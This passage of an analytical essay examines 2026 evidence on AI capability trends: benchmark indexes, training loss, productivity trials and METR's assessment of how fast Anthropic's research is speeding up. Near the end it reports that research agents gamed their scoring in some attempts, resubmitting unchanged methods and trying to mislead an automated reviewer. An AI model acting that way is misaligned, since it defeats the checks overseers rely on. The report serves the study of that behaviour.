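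Finally, a jump could have happened without appearing on METR's chart. The chart covers only public models and omits some of those. Its May page, for example, had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. An advance inside a laboratory would appear months later or not at all. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data, found capabilities there advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. A sudden gain equal to six months of ordinary progress could also be mistaken for noise if the confidence interval were as wide as the one for Opus 4.6.

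## Whether capability scores and training loss show a jump

A trend in AI ability can break in two ways. In a jump, progress worth years of the earlier trend arrives at once, and growth then continues at its old pace. In a bend, the slope changes and stays changed. One formula covers both, where t is time and s is the time since the break:

score = a + b × t + J + c × s

The last two terms apply only after the break. J is the size of the jump, c is the change in slope, and J ÷ b is the jump measured in years of progress at the earlier rate.

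One model above the trend isn't enough to tell a jump (J) from a bend (c). Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, and a model released six months after the break is 7 points above the old line. A jump of 7 points would explain it, and so would a bend to 29 points a year. A year after the break, a new model would still be 7 points above the line if there was a jump, but 14 points above if there was a bend. If each score is uncertain by 3 or 4 points, it takes roughly a year of new models to tell the two apart.

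### The dispute over emergent abilities

The first argument about jumps in language models' abilities was about how to score the models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

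Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced many of these leaps. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the sudden gains became gradual. They also made image models appear to have emergent abilities just by choosing a harsh metric.

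For example, if a task has ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten right is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises by about ten points from each row to the next. The right column is near zero in the first three rows, then jumps by 55 points in the last. Someone who measured single steps could have forecast that jump.

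Using a continuous metric removes some jumps in capability scores, but not all. Du and co-authors (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Loss predicted performance regardless of the model's size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, though, models stayed at random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when scored with a continuous metric. The threshold was the same for all of those tasks.

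### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index that merges many benchmarks should depend less on the quirks of any one metric. The ECI combined 37 of them in spring 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the model for a companion index of mathematics questions:

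chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI does the same with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. It can compare two models that took different tests, as long as results from other models link them, and harder benchmarks still separate the best models after they max out the easy ones. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

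The index shows one well-supported acceleration, in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April and finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast afterward. A later Epoch estimate has the faster trend starting in September 2024, with gains of about 14 points a year. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (RL) to work through a problem at length before answering.

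In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each of four capability records and checked how well they predicted the following six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so these records showed both a jump and an acceleration. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that accelerated cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply.

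In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, up from the previous high of 169 that Epoch reported for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier, so growth of 14 points a year would have brought the top score to about 168. Fable 5.2 was about 6 points, or five months, ahead of that trend. But Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score alone ran from 151.5 to 158.4, so a 6-point lead is weak evidence that the trend sped up a second time.

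### Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's index

The argument about a more recent break began with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, which uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones. The AECI had risen in a nearly straight line until Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's chart shows Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153 in February and Mythos Preview at about 161 two months later. A gain of eight points had previously taken about six months.

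Anthropic fitted the bend in more than one way. With the break at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The evidence for the second fit is weak, because when two models are two months apart, an error of 3 points in either score changes the slope between them by 18 points a year. Anthropic said it did not know whether the change would last. Nine days after the announcement, it released Opus 4.7, whose score was back on the earlier trend line.

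Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, listed four possible explanations that spring. Mythos Preview could be a fluke, or it could be the product of an unusually large training run, since it cost about five times as much to use and was probably about five times as large. The model might also have learned general skills for long tasks, or AI might already have been speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Todd favoured the first two explanations.

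Todd also noted that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's scale, though it was ahead of trend on Anthropic's. A commenter pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic data, so most of the difference probably comes from which trend the model is compared with. Anthropic had been behind the industry's best score, so its model could be far above the company's own trend but only on the industry's. Todd had also heard that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. That would make comparisons with other companies unreliable, but a linear error of this kind multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

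The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in late 2026, developed the catch-up idea into a fuller objection. On the ordinary ECI, OpenAI's slope doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Because each company sped up only once, the industry's best score did not accelerate to four times its original pace. Anthropic's speedup may therefore be only the gain from large-scale RL on reasoning, arriving a year after OpenAI's. This is a good argument against reading Anthropic's curve as a new acceleration of the whole field, but it is less good at explaining why the best ECI score then rose above the 2024 trend, if it really did.

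### What the unreleased models add

METR's November assessment of Anthropic added unreleased models to the AECI chart. The public models' scores alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and no change of pace afterwards, as Mowshowitz (2026) conceded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models rule that out because their scores keep rising further above the earlier trend. Including them raises the estimated speed-up since October 2025 from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.

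The LessWrong user dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart under several assumptions and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a moderately steeper line also fits the data quite well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

| Fit to the AECI | Slope after the break, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026, bend at Opus 4.5 | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026, bend at Opus 4.6 | 4.3 times |
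| METR, November 2026, bend in October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| dprkay, step and bend at Mythos Preview | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, step at Mythos Preview, bend ten weeks later | 1.69 times |

The size of Mythos Preview could plausibly explain a step in the scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but dprkay suggests this may apply only to the slope, so compute could still explain a one-off increase at Mythos Preview. Opus scores have lately risen by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. These rates can't both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. One reason for the difference may be that Anthropic now trains the smaller models partly on the output of the larger ones.

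The extra models also add less information than you would expect from their number. Two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay infers that they are different versions of the same trained model. Their scores differ from the public ones by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. The error bars are large, and dprkay allows that the bend could be noise that happens to match what people expected. Indexes of this kind may also tend to produce straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do.

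METR bases its confidence mostly on other evidence, and Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, though METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions also cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI itself causes most of the continuing speed-up.

A month later Anthropic published more of the curve. The new charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, according to a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, often far less. That makes it harder to attribute the whole year's gains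 to a few enormous training runs, although Mythos could be an exception, since he said only "most". Scores were still climbing seven months after Mythos Preview, as we would expect if the curve had a bend.

### OpenAI's training loss

Training loss avoids benchmarks altogether. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss on new text is the average of

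−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

and is also called log-perplexity. A perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record and proposed that developers use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the post gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing OpenAI's major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical (geometric mean) probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%.

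METR fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further multiplication of computing power should lower the loss by less than the one before.

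This is the closest any of these records comes to a jump, measured in years of the earlier trend. On METR's fit, loss fell by 0.117 in the nine months after the break, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then improved over a series of models, starting with GPT-5.3, rather than in a single model.

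The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI admits the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, and the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the early progress and exaggerate the factor of seven, but it could not have caused a break two years later.

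In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the model that arrived around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its human researchers had accumulated, and used a backlog of computing power on a few larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be long enough, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

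The figures fit the explanation that OpenAI's real progress was steady and only its releases were late. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a loss of 0.76 in about September 2026, loss fell by an average of 0.043 a year. If the explanation is right, that average is the proper baseline, and METR's 0.022 is too low because it mostly describes the stall. GPT-4.5, a very large model from February 2025, had also already reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5 did in 2026, so part of the steep section only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached at greater expense.

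A backlog runs out, however, so the two accounts imply different results for 2027. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at METR's recent rate, or in about a year and a half to two years at the long-run average. The backlog explanation also applies only to OpenAI. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and Anthropic's November model shows a sharp drop too. One model is limited evidence, but if Anthropic's loss keeps falling this fast, OpenAI's delays will explain only one of the two companies' declines.

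Loss is an incomplete guide to ability because it leaves out the effects of RL. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, for open-weight reasoning models, the ECI at a constant loss rises about half as fast as the best score. A developer can therefore make a great deal of progress that doesn't appear in its loss curve.

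OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but the ECI did not. To explain this, METR researchers proposed in December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they generate while working on a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model could then be much better at predicting text but gain less from long reasoning, which would keep its benchmark scores near the trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says its note was reviewed less than its usual reports.

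### A bend more than a jump

Overall, the capability scores fit a bend better than a jump. The step at Mythos Preview was worth about half a year of Anthropic's earlier progress, while a jump requires years, and the scores kept climbing steeply afterwards. The bend of 2024 is well established. Anthropic's bend of late 2025 is probably real, though its size could be anything from slight to threefold, and it is not yet clear whether the industry as a whole had a second bend. OpenAI's training loss did improve by years' worth of progress in months, but it is too early to say whether that was a new pace or progress that had been delayed.

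A jump would have supported the speed premise in its most alarming form, since institutions would have had no warning. But it would have been a single shock, and progress would then have returned to its old pace, giving them time to recover. A bend gives some warning, but progress stays faster afterwards, so institutions have less time to adjust to each gain. A gain of 30 points takes two years at 15 points a year and about one year at 29. If more bends follow, each period of adjustment will be shorter than the last, which is the continuous kind of fast takeoff that Christiano described.

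Scores and losses don't show which abilities will come next. When OpenAI published its losses, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This unpredictability fits the thresholds Du and co-authors found, and it doesn't rule out the late threshold Yudkowsky argued for in 2021.

Outsiders also learn about a bend in the trend late. In April 2026, one could reasonably call Mythos Preview a fluke. Seven months later, METR's report disclosed unreleased models that made this view hard to maintain. By then Anthropic, moving at 1.9 times its old pace, had made more progress than it would previously have made in a year.

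## Studies of how much AI speeds up AI research

If AI helps build better AI, the trends in capability scores and training loss could keep steepening. Researchers have tried to measure this effect by timing programmers, counting their output, surveying them, examining one developer's internal records, and giving whole research projects to AI agents. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, largely because the studies measure different things.

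### Timing developers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had to define each task before the draw because AI can lead people to write longer code or split work into more pieces, which raises output counts without getting more done.

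The trial measured

(average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and the result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. AI made the developers slower. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

An earlier experiment found that AI sped programmers up by 56%, but their task was to write a very basic web server, and the models had probably been trained on many similar programs. The projects in METR's trial averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, such as the size of the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't settle the other ten. They also warned that the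 result might not apply to other settings or later models.

Random assignment makes this trial the best causal evidence on the subject. But the developers were maintaining open-source software with the models of early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about AI research in 2026. Their misjudgment of AI's effect on their speed may stay relevant for longer. They believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

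METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut completion times by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR considers these figures very weak evidence of how much AI was helping by then.

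The main problem was that many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more of them decline. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

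For example, suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs by 10% on seven of ten equally long tasks and by 80% on the other three. The average cut is 31%, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured cut is 10%.

Timing the work was also harder than before, because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did something unrelated while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long each task had taken them. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. The refusals suggest that developers valued AI highly by then, but the developers in the first trial also liked it, even though it slowed them down.

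### From merged code to research output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger figures for the company's own staff. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

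Even if every line were as useful as before, research would speed up by much less than coding. If a project takes a researcher 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, such as reading, planning and interpreting results, AI that makes the coding eight times as fast cuts it to 2.5 hours and the researcher's total from 40 hours to 22.5. The researcher's work then goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only make it twice as fast.

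Now suppose the project also needs 40 hours of computer experiments, during which the researcher has to wait. The total time falls from 80 hours to 62.5, so the project finishes 1.28 times as fast. Finally, suppose that only half of the company's progress comes from research and the rest comes from larger training runs, which keep growing at the same rate. Overall progress is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.28 = 1.14 times as fast, so in this example coding eight times as fast speeds up AI progress by only 14%.

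The example assumes that every project keeps the same mix of coding and other work, so a researcher's code output could at most double, because projects can't get done more than twice as fast. Anthropic's eightfold rise therefore suggests that its staff have changed what they do, for example by replacing some planning with quick experiments, or by writing code they would once have considered not worth the effort.

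Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total useful output increases. His simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, research output is multiplied by 8^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, output is multiplied by 2.83.

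Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work. Each row of the table is consistent with the eightfold rise in code.

| Elasticity | How much faster coding is | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
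| 3 (code replaces other work easily) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is about the same whether code is a good or a poor replacement for other research work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time on it, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and the time they save goes into their other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough to produce that much.

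The result depends much more on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Since the cube root of 8 is 2, the uplift in the Cobb-Douglas model falls below two if that share was less than a third. Kwa chose one half because it is roughly the median of the values that people he asks find reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa divides the eightfold rise by 1.83, a rough central estimate, leaving a 4.4-fold rise. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift comes to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that longer code explains much more of the rise than this, because AI was already writing most of the code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and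 output then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times that level in the next two quarters.

That answer is reasonable on length but less so on usefulness, because people may be producing more and more code that contributes little. Kwa gives examples from METR, including someone who redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Researchers may also write more code than they need because writing it has become fun. Kwa still puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

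Data from other companies suggest that some of the work shifts from writing code to reviewing and fixing it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of studies of AI-assisted programming, cites records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it.

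Output counts are therefore useful mainly as a sign that something changed in late 2025 and 2026, and they don't measure how fast the models improve. In April 2026, when code output was already several times its old level, Anthropic said that the effect of AI on its overall pace was "well short" of a doubling. Kwa thinks both can be true. He cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that the speed of research and development rises with the 0.55 power of researcher uplift. By this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes research and development 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5.

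### Asking the staff

Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

In its own survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two can differ because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which tend to be worth less. On one version of the question, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

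In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a real fourfold gain would mean Anthropic's AI was as useful to the company as having no AI but a technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He considers this very unlikely. If people at Anthropic overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's first trial, a reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether that factor applies to newer tools and more practised users.

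Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also used a staff survey to argue that AI could not yet automate research, and relied partly on that survey to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research and development (R&D). In a review that May, METR wrote that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

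METR added that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. The speed premise requires only that acceleration. Surveys can help show whether it is happening, because asking the same questions every few months would reveal a trend even if everyone exaggerated, but they are a poor way to find out whether the gain is 1.5 times or 4 times.

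### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its assessment of November 5, 2026, METR first looked at how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and then at how much of the change is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

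METR's access was limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR neither asked nor was invited to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

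METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how these relate to wider abilities.

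The estimate from the AECI curve alone is 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The range matters for the speed premise. At 1.3 times the old pace, a year's progress would take about nine months, a change institutions would barely notice. It would take six months at twice the pace and four months at three times, which institutions would find very hard to keep up with.

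METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has doubled, AI would be adding 80% of the old pace and other causes 20%. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be adding only about a quarter of the old pace. METR thinks factors other than AI, though not training compute, probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

The AI mostly speeds people up, and METR reports that the AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

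Doubling the overall pace would require a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. In her article on the assessment, Cotra works backwards through the steps in the example above. Progress depends on training compute and better algorithms. If each contributed half the old pace and growth in compute didn't change, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

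Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, then under the Cobb-Douglas formula the required researcher uplift is 4 to 9, the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. The agreement is weak evidence, since her range is wide and self-reports have been badly wrong before.

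The same method gives a lower estimate for the spring of 2026. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 would make algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast (the square root of 2.83) and overall progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Eight times as much code therefore doesn't show that the pace of progress had doubled. If Cotra is right about the autumn, either the uplift was several times larger by then or AI was helping with much more than code.

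Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This is one of the most important findings for the speed premise, but it is also one of the hardest to check because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. A shortage of computing power for experiments, slow human review or poor research judgement could each become a bottleneck, and outsiders can't see how METR ruled them out.

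Besides that analysis, Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of its forecasts. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. It also noted that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions.

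METR's judgement is worth taking seriously partly because its staff did not expect the result. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Still, this is one evaluator's reading of one company's data. It supports the speed premise more than the other studies here do because it is the only one that measures overall progress directly, but readers must largely take on trust its attribution of the change to AI.

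The assessment also showed how far public statements can lag behind what a company knows. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

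### Research projects run by AI agents

Direct tests of automated research are easier for outsiders to examine. The most favourable results come from tasks with a score that an AI can try to raise. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

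In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a task closer to real research: finding training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour per attempt and shared their results. The score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

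The agents improved the models on all ten problems. Their top-scoring methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

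Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of that many scores favours lucky ones. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top score would be more than 2.5 standard deviations too high. Luck can't explain the gains on the unseen benchmarks, but it may have widened the agents' margin over the human ideas.

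The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight they tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Monitors caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI more determined to score well might be harder to catch.

They also tried a harder case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on a behavioural audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. But good results don't always carry over to larger systems. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weakest and best possible results, while two human researchers closed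 23%. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

In all these experiments, people chose the problem and decided how to score it. Anthropic says its staff's remaining advantage is in research judgement, such as deciding which problems matter and which results to trust. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The pairs were chosen partly because the researchers felt strongly about them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. Random guessing would average 50%, but would score about 60% or better on 92 pairs roughly one time in 25.

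That is a poor result, and it fits METR's finding that models do worse on its judgement tasks than on tasks a program can mark. But a model can disagree with experts and still pick research that succeeds, and the experts often disagreed with each other. Anthropic's own test of judgement gave a more hopeful result. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models to suggest the next step. A Claude model that could see how each session ended judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Since Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, these figures don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers, but they suggest that the models' judgement is improving.

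How much AI agents' poor judgement will slow AI research depends on how much of the research needs good judgement. Anthropic argues that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and agents are already good at that kind of work. If so, progress could accelerate a great deal while people still choose the direction of research.

Alignment research may benefit less from AI. Chen and colleagues expect that it could improve more slowly than capabilities, because some failures appear only after an AI has worked for days, and observing them takes many long experiments. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research could produce a convincing safety case with errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A laboratory would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. Automation supports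 the speed premise, but it could therefore weaken the trust premise by producing more powerful models faster than anyone can learn whether to rely on them.

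## Models and forecasts of AI improving AI

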